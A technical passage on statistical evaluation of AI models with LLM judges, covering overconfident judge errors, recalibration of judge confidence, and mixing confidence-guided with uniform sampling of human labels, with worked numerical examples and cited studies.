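In the same experiment, the correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was only 0.07. If errors in answering follow the same pattern, a judge much weaker than the judged model shares few of that model's specific mistakes and misses them mainly because it cannot solve the item. Shared beliefs would matter more when the judge is only slightly weaker.

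### Whether the missed mistakes are confident ones

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, recorded confidence. They tested two models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, that return a probability for each permitted grade and write no text. These two models and three ordinary language models graded essays, chatbot replies and other responses against about 5,000 criteria for which human grades existed. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong grade, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three vendors as the language models also repeated these errors.

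Some of these shared errors may reflect grading conventions that the judges were never told about. On most of the panels with graded scales, Jev and the language models gave lower grades than the human raters. If an evaluator treats the human label as the truth, these still count as confident errors, and a second AI judge will rarely correct them. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated that replacing Jev's least confident verdicts with those of language models would raise accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the best possible cutoffs.

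None of this directly shows that a judge is more confident about a stronger model's mistakes than about a weaker model's. Zhou et al. and Krumdick et al. analyzed verdicts, not confidence, and Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges with each other. A judge that accepts 83% of a strong model's wrong answers could in principle accept them with a confidence of only 0.6.

The argument for expecting high confidence is that a judge can respond only to what it detects. If the judge can't find the flaw in a wrong answer, the answer looks much like a correct one and should get about the same confidence. Some results described earlier fit this account. Kim and Kang's models barely separated plausible wrong answers from correct ones. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is subtly wrong, Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 gave many verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence but were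 right much less often than that.

Radharapu and colleagues come closest to showing how calibration varies with difficulty by comparing JudgeBench with the easier RewardBench, but the two benchmarks differ in more than difficulty. None of these tests compared stronger and weaker judged models on the same questions.

### The variance ratio as confident errors increase

The ten-thousand-item example shows what happens to the estimate if the inference is correct. The judge's reported error rates are still 0.40 for the uncertain group and 0.02 for the confident group, and only the confident group's true error rate changes.

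| Confident group's true error rate | Errors in that group | Share of all the judge's errors | Variance ratio | Standard error, uniform | Standard error, confidence-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 160 | 1/6 | 1.00 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 0.05 | 400 | 1/3 | 1.76 | 1.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 0.10 | 800 | 1/2 | 2.52 | 1.8 points | 2.9 points |
| 0.20 | 1,600 | 2/3 | 3.28 | 2.2 points | 4.0 points |

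The ratio rises by 0.76 in each row because the share of errors in the confident group rises by one-sixth each time. Confidence-guided sampling gives a labeled item in that group a weight of 96 instead of the uniform 20, so each error there contributes 4.8 times as much to the variance ratio's numerator as to its denominator. In the uncertain group the weight is 4.8 instead of 20, a factor of 0.24. The variance ratio is the average of these two factors over all the judge's errors:

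variance ratio = 4.8 × s + 0.24 × (1 − s)

where s is the share of errors in the confident group. It exceeds 1 when s is more than one-sixth, which is the share that the judge's own claims imply.

The ratio therefore rises quickly at first and then levels off. Raising the confident group's error rate from 0.02 to 0.05 adds as much to the ratio as raising it from 0.10 to 0.20. The ratio cannot exceed 4.8, its value if every error were in the confident group. This ceiling is the average claimed uncertainty divided by the confident group's claimed uncertainty, so it is much higher for a judge with more extreme confidence. If the judge claimed an uncertainty of 0.001 for that group instead of 0.02, the ceiling would be about 81.

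The variance keeps rising by the same amount with each additional confident error. Between the first and last rows, the label-dependent variance grows about eightfold under confidence-guided sampling, compared with 2.5 times under uniform sampling. The ratio flattens only because the uniform estimate also gets worse. At an error rate of 0.20, the uniform estimate is no more accurate than one from 500 random human labels without a judge. Even a useful judge can at most halve the number of labels needed when it is no more accurate than the judged model and its verdicts are corrected with randomly chosen labels, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*.

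### When a stronger model does less harm

A judge may make few errors of any kind when the model it judges is very strong. Suppose the model passes 95% of the 10,000 items, and the judge is wrong on 5% of the uncertain group and 1% of the confident group. The judge then makes 100 errors in the uncertain group and 80 in the confident group. It now overstates its error rate in both groups, so it isn't overconfident in either. The variance ratio is still 2.27, because 44% of the errors are in the confident group, while the judge's stated error rates imply only 17%.

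However, the standard error is 0.9 points with confidence-guided sampling and 0.6 with uniform sampling, both well below the 1.4 points in the first row of the table. An evaluator who only needs to know whether the model passes more than 90% of items can accept either, but the choice of sampling rule still matters for distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 4% one. The reported interval is also less trustworthy than the small standard error implies, because in about 43% of runs humans would label none of the 80 confident errors.

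A weak judge may also report low confidence on the items that are too hard for it. In the third row of the table, the judge makes 800 errors among 8,000 confident items. Suppose it is wrong on 40% of about 1,700 hard items among these and on 2% of the rest. If it reported an uncertainty of 0.40 on the hard items, its reported uncertainty would be accurate again and the variance ratio would return to 1.00, with just as many errors as before. Under the square-root rule, the ratio would be about 0.65. A judge that reported the same low confidence on every item would also do no harm, because confidence-guided sampling would then be uniform.

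Some evidence suggests that a judge can make widely shared confident errors and still have informative confidence overall. Jev's and the Decider's confidence helped rank their errors on six of the seven panels with graded scales, and Jev's probabilities were calibrated on the panels with yes-or-no criteria. The variance depends on how many of the judge's high-confidence judgments are wrong.

To tell which case holds, an evaluator could have humans label 100 of the new model's answers, drawn at random from the confident group. They would find five or more judge errors about 5% of the time if the judge's true error rate in that group is 0.02, and about 98% of the time if it is 0.10. In the example, confidence-guided sampling already supplies about 83 such labels, which would usually reveal a large excess of errors, but only after the evaluator has spent most of the budget on the uncertain group.

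Researchers could test the mechanism more directly using questions with known answers. They would keep the judge and the questions fixed, collect wrong answers from a series of increasingly capable models, and record the judge's stated uncertainty whenever it accepts a wrong answer as correct. If that uncertainty stays low or falls as the models improve, the judge is responding to how convincing the answers look. If it rises along with the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, selecting items by the judge's confidence still sends human labels to the right ones.

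## Recalibrating the judge's confidence with human labels

An evaluator with some human labels can measure how often the judge is wrong at each level of confidence and use these error rates in place of the ones its confidence implies. In the ten-thousand-item example, the judge's confident verdicts have an implied error rate of 2% but are wrong 10% of the time. Using the measured rates there is enough to remove the loss caused by confidence-guided sampling. The result is only slightly better than uniform sampling, however, because the measured rates also show that the judge's confidence predicts its errors less well than the implied rates suggested.

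### The procedure

The evaluator puts the test set in random order, divides it into blocks and works through them:

1. In the first block, every item has the same chance of going to a human.
2. For each labeled item, the evaluator records the judge's confidence and the squared error (Y − f)².
3. The evaluator fits a map, a formula that takes a level of confidence and returns the expected squared error.
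4. In the next block, each item's inclusion probability π is proportional to the square root of its fitted error.
5. After each block, the evaluator refits the map with all the labels collected so far.

If humans label 100 items in each of five 2,000-item blocks, they would label about 20 uncertain and 80 confident items in the first block and find about eight errors in each group. The measured error rates are then 0.40 and 0.10, so in the second block an uncertain item is twice as likely to go to a human as a confident one, and humans label about 33 uncertain and 67 confident items. The estimate stays unbiased because each block's inclusion probabilities depend only on labels from earlier blocks.

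### Choosing the form of the map

Temperature scaling has one parameter, T. It converts the confidence c into log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), divides by T and converts the result back to a probability. A T above 1 lowers every confidence above one half. The method assumes that the judge's log-odds are too large, or too small, by the same factor everywhere. In the example, the best-fitting T is about 1.76, which changes the claimed error rates of 0.40 and 0.02 to 0.44 and 0.10. These are close enough to the true rates of 0.40 and 0.10 to make no visible difference to the variance.

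Temperature scaling leaves a confidence of one half unchanged at any temperature T, so it can't describe a judge that is usually wrong at confidences somewhat above one half. Landesberg's judge was like this for moderate token probabilities. A confidence of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so Afrin and Shihab replace it with one minus a millionth. A temperature of 1.76 raises the implied error rate from a millionth to about 0.0004, so the arbitrary replacement value still largely determines the item's inclusion probability.

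Platt scaling multiplies the judge's log-odds by one number and adds another. The added number lets it correct a judge that is too generous or too strict overall. In the example, the two parameters reproduce both error rates exactly. Platt scaling still assumes that the true log-odds are a linear function of the claimed ones.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the error rate never rises as confidence rises. It sorts the labeled items by confidence and merges neighboring levels wherever the measured rates are in the wrong order. If the rates from least to most confident are 0.40, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.05, it combines the middle two levels and assigns their joint average to both. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) uses the method to match the scores of three AI judges to 330 human scores, with a separate map for each judge and kind of score. The judges had graded more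 harshly than the doctors, so the maps raised their scores, which also squeezed them into a narrower range because the scale stopped at 5. When a map gives several confidence levels the same fitted error, items at those levels have the same inclusion probability.

Binning makes the weakest assumption about how error varies with confidence. The evaluator groups similar confidence levels and uses the measured error rate in each group, so the fitted error can rise or fall from one bin to the next. The method suits stated confidence, which often takes only a few round values, but each bin needs its own labels. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time in a bin, a random sample of ten human labels will reveal no errors about 35% of the time.

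Comparisons of these maps disagree about which is best. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical question answering, finds that isotonic regression often reduces calibration error more than Platt scaling. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combines the verdicts of several judges into one score and finds that isotonic regression overfits when the scores take few distinct values. Temperature scaling could not correct the lopsided errors of the combined score. Platt scaling did reasonably well on every data set, and the paper recommends it when labels are scarce. When choosing items to label, a map with few parameters is probably safer at first, because setting the inclusion probabilities requires only roughly correct ratios between error rates.

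### Learning the judge's errors as labels arrive

Confidence-driven inference (Gligorić et al., 2024) follows the procedure above with a more flexible map. The researchers prompt the language model for an annotation, then prompt it again for the probability that the annotation is correct. They train a model to predict the squared error from that probability.

The error model is XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained on the errors that the previous trees left. Gligorić and colleagues use 2,000 trees that each divide the confidence scale into at most eight ranges. The model doesn't assume that errors fall as confidence rises, so it can learn that the judge is wrong more often at 95% confidence than at 85%. Each tree closes a thousandth of the remaining gap between prediction and data, so all 2,000 close at most roughly 86% of the original gap. This should usually keep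 the fitted error above zero even where humans have found no errors. To estimate a regression coefficient instead of an average, the researchers also multiply π by a measure of how strongly the item influences the coefficient.

To test the method with poor confidence scores, Gligorić and colleagues added random noise to GPT-4o's stated confidence in a task about news headlines on global warming. The gain in effective sample size over human labels alone shrank as the noise grew, but it stayed positive and larger than the gain from uniform sampling with the same annotations. This is encouraging, but random noise is a mild form of miscalibration because it makes confident and unconfident items more alike, which moves a learned map toward uniform sampling. The test did not include a judge whose confidence stays high on a particular kind of difficult item. Gligorić and colleagues warn that badly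 chosen inclusion probabilities can be worse than uniform ones.

In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) predict the human label instead of the judge's error. They sample uniformly until they have 30 human labels, then train one model to predict the label from the outputs of several judges and another to predict how much the labels vary around that prediction. Each item's chance of being sent for human labeling is proportional to the predicted standard deviation, with a fixed minimum. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a set precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learned sampling rule, because the method also changes the predictions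 and how it computes intervals.

### What recalibration recovers in the two-group example

With measured error rates of 0.40 and 0.10, the square-root rule sends humans about 167 uncertain items and 333 confident ones, compared with 417 and 83 under confidence-guided sampling with the claimed rates. The weight of a confident item falls from 96 to 24, and the variance ratio falls from 2.52 to 0.90.

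Most of this improvement comes from replacing the claimed rates with measured ones. Sampling in proportion to the measured rates, without the square root, lowers the ratio to 1.00, as it would for any calibrated judge with pass-or-fail verdicts. The square root accounts for the rest. The table compares three rules at several true error rates for the confident group.

| Confident group's true error rate | π proportional to claimed rate | π proportional to square root of claimed rate | π proportional to square root of measured rate |
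|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, as claimed | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 1.76 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.10 | 2.52 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 3.28 | 1.26 | 0.98 |

A ratio of 0.90 means that 500 labels give about the same precision as 556 uniformly sampled ones, and the standard error falls only from 1.8 to 1.7 points. The gain is small because the judge errs only four times as often on uncertain items as on confident ones, rather than the twenty times its confidence implies. When the judge is more overconfident, recalibration prevents more damage but improves less on uniform sampling. The random first block reduces the gain slightly further, raising the overall ratio to about 0.92.

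### Errors that share a confidence level

The judge gives all 8,000 confident items the same confidence, 0.98, and is wrong on 800 of them. Any map from confidence to error gives all 8,000 the same error estimate, so humans are no more likely to see the wrong verdicts among them than the right ones. Binning and tree models can reorder the confidence levels, but they can't distinguish between items at the same level.

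To do that, the evaluator needs other information about each item. Suppose again that most of the confident errors fall on about 1,700 hard items. A feature that identified the hard items perfectly would lower the best variance ratio from 0.90 to 0.65. A rougher feature that flagged 70% of the hard items and 10% of the others would lower it to 0.81. Possible features include the topic, the length of the answer, disagreement from a second judge, and whether the judge's own solution matches the answer it is grading. But with each extra feature, the error model has more to learn from the same few labels. A second judge also helps less if it shares the first one's mistakes.

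Earlier evaluations are another source of information. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses results from past models to predict how a new model will do on each benchmark question. Its sampling rule gives weight both to reducing the variance of the estimate and to improving the prediction model. The method reduces the number of benchmark questions run, not the number of human labels, but an evaluator with human grades for several older models' answers to the same questions could use them in a similar way. The grades would show which questions are hard, though a stronger model may fail on different ones.

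The judge's internal activations may also contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. Radharapu and colleagues trained probes on these activations and tested them on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. On questions with a correct answer, the probes' expected calibration error was 0.018 to 0.075, compared with 0.074 to 0.213 for stated confidence. Relabeling the same confidence levels could also improve calibration. But the probes gave high confidence to fewer verdicts, and a larger share of those were right, so they probably separated some errors that stated confidence had grouped with correct verdicts.

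### When the labels give the wrong map

An overconfident judge makes its most damaging errors on the items it is most confident about, which may also get the fewest labels. Suppose the evaluator chooses the first 100 labels in proportion to claimed uncertainty instead of at random. Only about 17 fall in the confident group, and in about 17% of runs humans find no errors among them, even though the group's true error rate is 10%. A binned map then gives the whole group a fitted error of zero, so humans never label another item from it and the estimate becomes biased.

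A very small fitted error is nearly as bad as zero. If the map returned 0.001 for the confident group, the square-root rule would have a variance ratio of 2.52, the same as with neither recalibration nor the square root. A simple precaution is to add one imaginary error and one imaginary correct verdict to each level before computing its error rate. With no errors in 17 labels, the fitted error is then 1/19, or about 0.05, and the variance ratio is 0.92.

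A random first block makes this failure unlikely. Its 80 or so labels from the confident group would usually contain between 3 and 13 errors, and anywhere in that range the ratio stays below 0.96 if the rate for the uncertain group is about right. A map that is wrong by a factor of two does little harm here. The risk is higher with a judge that really is accurate when confident, because at an error rate of 0.02, humans find no errors among 80 labels about 20% of the time. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* reports that calibration can need fewer labels on harder data sets, possibly because they provide more errors to learn from.

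After the first block, the evaluator chooses which items to label by confidence, so the labeled items no longer represent the test set. In the original confidence-guided sample, the judge is wrong on about 175 of the 500 labeled items (35%), compared with 16% overall. A bin that covered both groups would therefore have a fitted error more than twice as high as it should be, unless the evaluator weighted each label by 1/π when fitting the map. The weights are needed when the map combines confidence levels or when selection also depended on something the map ignores. Otherwise, the labels within each level are a random sample and need no weighting.

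Errors in the human labels also distort the map. Choi and colleagues point out that error rates measured against fallible labels reflect the judge's agreement with the annotator rather than its correctness. If humans mislabel 5% of items at random, a judge with a true error rate of 2% appears to be wrong 6.8% of the time. Evaluators who know how often their annotators err can correct for this if the judge and the annotators don't tend to make mistakes on the same items. That assumption is doubtful for answers that are wrong but plausible.

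### Using a map from another task

Reusing a map from an earlier task might save labels. In a September 2026 audit, Afrin and Shihab fitted maps for 13 judges in one area, such as mathematics or coding, and applied them in another. They tested 1,176 combinations across eight areas and two models whose answers the judges scored. When an area was the source, they fitted the map on 24 of its 40 items. When it was the target, they tested the other area's map on those same 24 items and could fit a new map on the remaining 16.

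The table covers the 448 transfers for the eight main judges. A transfer counts as harmful if the map gave a worse Brier score than the judge's original probabilities.

| Map | Labels used to fit it | Average change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One other area | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | One other area | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | One other area | −0.078 | 33% |
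| Temperature scaling | All other areas | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new area | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new area | −0.136 | 12% |

Sixteen human labels from the new area were more useful than any recalibration map fitted in another area. Reused maps did worse with better judges. For four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt maps from another area were harmful in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, such maps raised the Brier score (lower is better) by 0.052 on average, while maps fitted to sixteen new labels lowered it by 0.052 and were never harmful.

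These figures are less informative about choosing items to label than they seem. Answering 0.5 every time would have improved the main judges' average Brier score by 0.164, about as much as temperature scaling did. Much of the improvement may therefore come from flattening the probabilities, which would make the sampling nearly uniform. A fifth of the Platt maps from other areas were also almost flat, giving every item a probability close to the pass rate of the area they came from. Such a map can have a poor Brier score in an area with a different pass rate, but it still leads to uniform sampling and does not harm the choice of items. The audit did not measure whether the maps preserved the ratios between error rates, on which the sampling depends.

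Afrin and Shihab also tested whether a difference in accuracy between the two areas predicts that a map will fail. The correlation between that difference and the map's effect was only 0.25, with a 95% interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 for answers from the second model. They prove that unlabeled items cannot show whether a map will fail. Two new tasks can look identical to the evaluator even though the same score corresponds to a 25% chance of a correct answer in one and 75% in the other, so any map must be off by at least 25 points in one of them. Giving more weight to old items that resemble the new ones did not help, because the texts from different areas hardly overlapped.

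The answers in the audit came only from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so it does not test what happens when a strong judged model replaces a weak one. In the two-group example, if the confident group's error rate was 0.02 for the old model and is 0.10 for the new one, using the old map with the square-root rule gives a variance ratio of 1.04, and refitting the map lowers it to 0.90.

### Correcting the judge's predictions

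The same labels can also improve the prediction f in the estimate. If the judge is wrong on 10% of its confident verdicts, the evaluator can replace a confident pass with 0.9 and a confident fail with 0.1. This lowers the expected squared error in that group from 0.10 to 0.09, and the same correction in the uncertain group lowers it from 0.40 to 0.24. Under uniform sampling, the label-dependent part of the variance falls by 25%, compared with only 10% from choosing items with the recalibrated verdicts. Choosing items well after correcting the predictions lowers it by a further 5%.

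*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, October 2026) goes further by correcting the judge's internal activations while leaving its parameters unchanged. At one layer of the network, a linear formula computes a small adjustment for each item from the activations and the judge's original rating scores. The remaining layers then turn the adjusted activations into probabilities for each rating. Lyu and colleagues train the formula on individual human ratings so that these probabilities match how human opinion divides. For Qwen2.5-7B, this means training about 115,000 parameters, compared with 10.1 million for the fine-tuning method they tested.

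They then simulated estimating the share of favorable human ratings in two data sets, HelpSteer2 and the coding part of HelpSteer3. They used a fully labeled 40% of each test set to decide how much the estimate should rely on the judge. In the rest, each item had a 10% chance of receiving human labels. They repeated this draw 1,000 times for each of five random splits of the data. The table shows the change in effective sample size compared with averaging the human labels alone. Dirichlet calibration and NAPHA adjust only the judge's output probabilities.

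| Judge's probabilities | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 code |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | +2% | −40% |
| NAPHA | +16% | +9% |
| Dirichlet calibration | +21% | +26% |
| Human-Residual Steering | +38% | +39% |

On the coding data, 100 labels combined with the uncorrected judge were only as useful as 60 labels alone. Predicting the average human rating for every item would have done better, matching the result from human labels alone. The loss also depends on the sampling method. When an independent coin flip decides whether each item is labeled, the number of labels varies, so an average error in the judge's predictions adds variance. With a fixed number of labels and a well-chosen reliance on the judge, the uncorrected judge should do little or no worse than human labels alone. Part of the benefit from every correction in the table may therefore come from removing this average error.

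All of these gains came with uniform sampling. When Lyu and colleagues also sent humans more of the items with large predicted errors, the effective sample size changed by −1% on HelpSteer2 and +1% on the coding data. In this test, at least, human labels helped far more when used to correct the predictions than when used to choose which items humans should label.

The gains don't count the labels used to train the correction and to decide how much to rely on the judge, and they come from one judge on two related data sets. With only 100 training items, the steering method beat Dirichlet calibration, a simpler correction, on one of three benchmarks and was slightly worse on the other two. It also transferred poorly to new benchmarks. Across seven benchmarks, its average prediction error was 0.473 when it was trained on the same benchmark, compared with 0.489 for Dirichlet calibration. When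 both were trained on a different benchmark, the steering method's error was 0.850 and Dirichlet calibration's was 0.732, both still below the uncorrected judge's 1.096.

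## Mixing confidence-guided and uniform sampling

Recalibration needs human labels, and an evaluator often has none when choosing the first items to label. Mixing works without any. The evaluator moves every inclusion probability part of the way toward the uniform one, so that no item becomes very unlikely to reach a human, however confident the judge is. If π is an item's confidence-guided inclusion probability and b is the share of items that the budget covers, the mixed rule is

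mixed probability = (1 − τ)π + τb

where τ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting τ to 0 gives pure confidence-guided sampling, and setting it to 1 gives uniform sampling. Because π averages b over the test set, the mixture does too, so the expected number of labels stays the same. Zrnic and Candès introduced the rule for active inference to stop near-zero uncertainty estimates from inflating the variance.

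In the ten-thousand-item example, b is 0.05 and the confidence-guided probabilities are 0.208 for an uncertain item and 0.0104 for a confident one. With τ = 0.5, these probabilities become 0.129 and 0.030. Humans then label about 258 uncertain items and 242 confident ones, instead of 417 and 83. The weight of a confident item falls from 96 to 33.

### A limit on the damage

Mixing guarantees that the variance ratio never exceeds 1/τ. Since π cannot be negative, the mixed probability is at least τb. Dividing an item's expected squared error e² by the mixed probability therefore gives at most e²/(τb), and averaging over all items gives

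E[ e² / ((1 − τ)π + τb) ] ≤ E[e²] / (τb)

Under uniform sampling, the quantity on the left is E[e²]/b. Under mixed sampling, it is at most 1/τ times as large, which is 2 times for τ = 0.5 and 4 times for τ = 0.25. The proof doesn't depend on any property of the judge, so this limit holds even if the judge's confidence is meaningless or its errors all fall where it is most confident.

Another way to carry out the mixed rule shows the same limit. For each item, the evaluator picks the uniform rule with probability τ and the confidence-guided rule otherwise, then sends the item to a human with that rule's inclusion probability. The items sent under the uniform rule form a uniform sample. With τ = 0.5 and a budget of 500, that sample has about 250 labels, so the full set of labels is at least as informative as about 250 uniformly sampled ones.

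The ratio reaches 1/τ only if every error falls on an item with a confidence-guided probability of zero. The table shows the actual ratios for three versions of the example. In all three, the judge is wrong on 40% of the uncertain items, which matches its stated confidence.

| τ | Claims 0.02 on confident items, true rate 0.02 | Claims 0.02, true rate 0.10 | Claims 0.001, true rate 0.02 | Limit (1/τ) |
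|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.52 | 13.6 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.87 | 1.68 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 1.38 | 0.85 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.02 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

With τ = 0.5, mixing removes almost all the harm from the overconfident judge. It also gives the accurate judge its best ratio, about 0.60, because the equal mixture nearly matches the square-root rule. The judge that reports 0.001 benefits most, because making even a tenth of the sampling uniform lowers its ratio from 13.6 to 1.68.

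When the confidence-guided rule is very good, mixing increases the variance, but this increase is also bounded. The mixed probability is at least (1 − τ)π, so the label-dependent variance is at most 1/(1 − τ) times the variance under confidence-guided sampling alone. Because 1/x is convex, the mixture's variance ratio is also at most the weighted average of the two pure rules' ratios, so mixing is never worse than the worse of the two rules.

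Statisticians have long used the same technique in importance sampling, where they call it a defensive mixture. As *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) explains, blending a share α of the original distribution into the new one keeps every weight at or below 1/α, so the variance stays finite. Raising α tightens this limit but moves the method back toward plain random sampling, which can be very inefficient when the new distribution is good. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) recommends including a defensive component as good practice, but warns that the variance can be much larger than that of the best distribution in the mixture. That loss can be unlimited in importance sampling because an ideal distribution can bring the variance to zero. With independent coin flips, the label-dependent part of the variance never falls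 to zero unless the judge makes no errors, so the factor of 1/(1 − τ) applies.

The 1/τ limit applies when an independent coin flip decides whether each item is labeled. If the evaluator instead draws exactly 500 labels, the ratio can exceed any limit in the extreme case where the judge makes the same error on nearly every item, because uniform sampling then has almost no variance. In the overconfident example, fixing the number of labels hardly changes the ratio of 1.02.

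Mixing also makes the confidence interval more reliable. With τ = 0.5 and a 5% budget, no weight exceeds 1/(0.5 × 0.05) = 40. For the judge that claims 0.001, humans label about 202 confident items instead of 5, so the share of runs in which they label none of the 160 confident errors falls from about 91% to about 2%.

*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) makes such a minimum an explicit condition. The method chooses one item at a time from those that humans have not yet labeled. Its large-sample intervals require each remaining item's chance of being chosen next to be at least τ divided by the number of remaining items, for some fixed τ above zero. Mixing with uniform sampling guarantees this.

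### Choosing τ

An evaluator with no labeled data can only fix τ in advance. Zrnic and Candès use 0.5 by default when they work through items one at a time. One argument for this value is that it keeps the variance within twice that of either uniform or confidence-guided sampling. In general, the variance is at most 1/τ times that of uniform sampling and at most 1/(1 − τ) times that of confidence-guided sampling, so any other τ raises one of these limits above 2.

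With labeled data from the past, the evaluator can choose τ by minimizing

Σ (Y − f)² / ((1 − τ)π + τb)

over the past items, where π is the probability that the confidence-guided rule would give each one. This sum estimates the part of the variance that depends on the sampling rule. The past labels should be a random sample, or else each term needs a weight of its own to correct for how the earlier evaluator selected it.

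If past data showed that the overconfident judge's true error rates were 0.40 and 0.10, the sum would be smallest at τ = 0.79, where the variance ratio is 0.90. No rule could do better at those rates, because with only two levels of confidence the mixture can produce any ratio of inclusion probabilities from 20:1 to 1:1. For the accurate judge the best value is τ = 0.48, so the default of 0.5 is nearly ideal for an accurate judge but too low for an overconfident one.

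Tuning τ on past data is risky when the judged model has improved since then. Suppose the judge was wrong on only 0.1% of confident items from an older model. The best value on those data is τ = 0, because the proportional rule is exactly right for error rates of 0.40 and 0.001. If the judge is wrong on 10% of confident items from the new model, τ = 0 gives the evaluator a variance ratio of 2.52 and no limit to rely on. Too few past labels can cause the same problem. If humans found no errors among the past confident items, every error in the sum comes from the uncertain group, and the minimum is again at τ = 0. Setting a lower limit on τ, such as 0.25, before tuning avoids both failures. The limit has no effect when the best value is already higher, as it is for both judges above.

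Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, questioned whether the confidence-guided part contributes anything. They reran Zrnic and Candès's public code on the same election survey, changing only τ. Over ten runs, the intervals were slightly narrower with uniform sampling (τ = 1) than with the default equal mixture (τ = 0.5). On two other real data sets and a synthetic one, uniform sampling gave intervals comparable to those of the equal mixture and often narrower.

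They then proved that a standard online-learning rule settles on the constant probability that the budget allows if each inclusion probability may depend on earlier items but not on the current one. This is reasonable, since without information about the current item there is no reason to treat it differently. But it does not show that the judge's confidence on the current item is useless, because the mixed rule uses that information.

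A simpler explanation is that there was little to gain. If a model's probabilities are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the estimate uses them as predictions, the equal mixture has about 0.94 times the variance of uniform sampling. Its intervals would be only about 3% narrower, and modest miscalibration could make them wider instead.

### Searching for the best point between the two rules

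Li and colleagues turn the choice of τ into a systematic search, which they call robust sampling. They start from any confidence-guided rule π and define a path of sampling rules from π to uniform sampling that keeps the expected number of labels fixed. The position on the path is given by ρ, which is 0 at π and 1 at uniform sampling.

The linear path is the mixed rule above, with ρ in place of τ. The geometric path raises each π to the power 1 − ρ and rescales the results to fit the budget. If π is proportional to claimed uncertainty u, the rule halfway along the geometric path is the square-root rule. Li and colleagues recommend the geometric path as the default because it performed best among the paths they compared.

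Unlike the linear path, the geometric path does not prevent sampling probabilities near zero. For the judge that claims an error rate of 0.001 on confident items but is wrong on 2% of them, the variance ratio at the halfway point is 1.00 on the geometric path and 0.61 on the linear one. If the judge claimed an error rate of one in a million instead, the ratios would be about 21 and 0.61. An item with a claimed uncertainty of exactly zero has a sampling probability of zero everywhere on the geometric path except at the uniform end. The 1/τ limit therefore applies only to the linear path, unless the evaluator adds a minimum probability.

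To choose ρ, the evaluator first collects labels on an initial set of items, called the burn-in, which counts toward the budget. These labels provide an estimate ê² of the expected squared error on each kind of item. The evaluator then tries a grid of values of ρ and keeps the one that minimizes

(1/n) Σ ê² / π_ρ

where π_ρ is the item's inclusion probability at that point on the path. Li and colleagues prove that the true variance is a convex function of ρ on both paths, so the search does not have to deal with several separate low points. With estimated error rates of 0.40 and 0.10, the search returns ρ = 0.79 on the linear path and 0.77 on the geometric one. Both give the same inclusion probabilities and the best possible ratio of 0.90. With more than two levels of confidence, the two paths would generally lead to different rules.

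*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* searches a wider set of sampling rules by fitting a flexible curve to minimize a variance estimated from burn-in or training labels. The curve can take shapes that neither path allows, but the result still depends on how well those labels show where the judge makes errors.

### When some reliance on confidence helps

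As Li and colleagues show, a small step from uniform sampling toward the judge's confidence lowers the variance if items with a higher π tend to have larger squared errors. On the linear path, this follows from the slope of E[e²/π_ρ] at ρ = 1:

slope = E[ e² × (π − b) ] / b²

If the slope is positive, variance rises as ρ approaches 1, so a value slightly below 1 gives lower variance than uniform sampling. Because the mean of π is b, the expectation in the numerator is the covariance between squared error and inclusion probability.

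Full reliance beats uniform sampling only if e²/u tends to rise with u, the stricter condition derived earlier. In the two-group example, full reliance does harm once the confident group's error rate exceeds 0.02, while some reliance still helps as long as that rate is below 0.40. The overconfident judge's rate is 0.10, so some reliance helps but full reliance does harm. For this judge, e² × π averages 0.0175, compared with 0.008 if squared error and π were unrelated. Any τ between about 0.53 and 1 beats uniform sampling, whereas full reliance (τ = 0) has a ratio of 2.52.

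The condition gives the right direction but not how far to go or how much an evaluator would gain. If the judge is wrong on 20% of confident items, the covariance is still positive, but the best mixture has a ratio of only 0.98, and sampling with any τ below about 0.79 is worse than uniform sampling.

### Why the search can return no mixing

The search is informative when π and ê² come from different sources, such as the judge's stated confidence and the burn-in labels, because the labels can then show that the confidence was wrong. But an evaluator who has already estimated the errors may well set π proportional to ê, and then the search always returns ρ = 0.

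Li and colleagues prove this with the Cauchy–Schwarz argument given earlier for the best inclusion probabilities, using estimated errors in place of the true ones. The starting rule is already the best one if the estimates are right, so any step toward uniform sampling appears to make it worse. The search cannot reveal errors in the estimates because it evaluates the rule with the same estimates that produced it.

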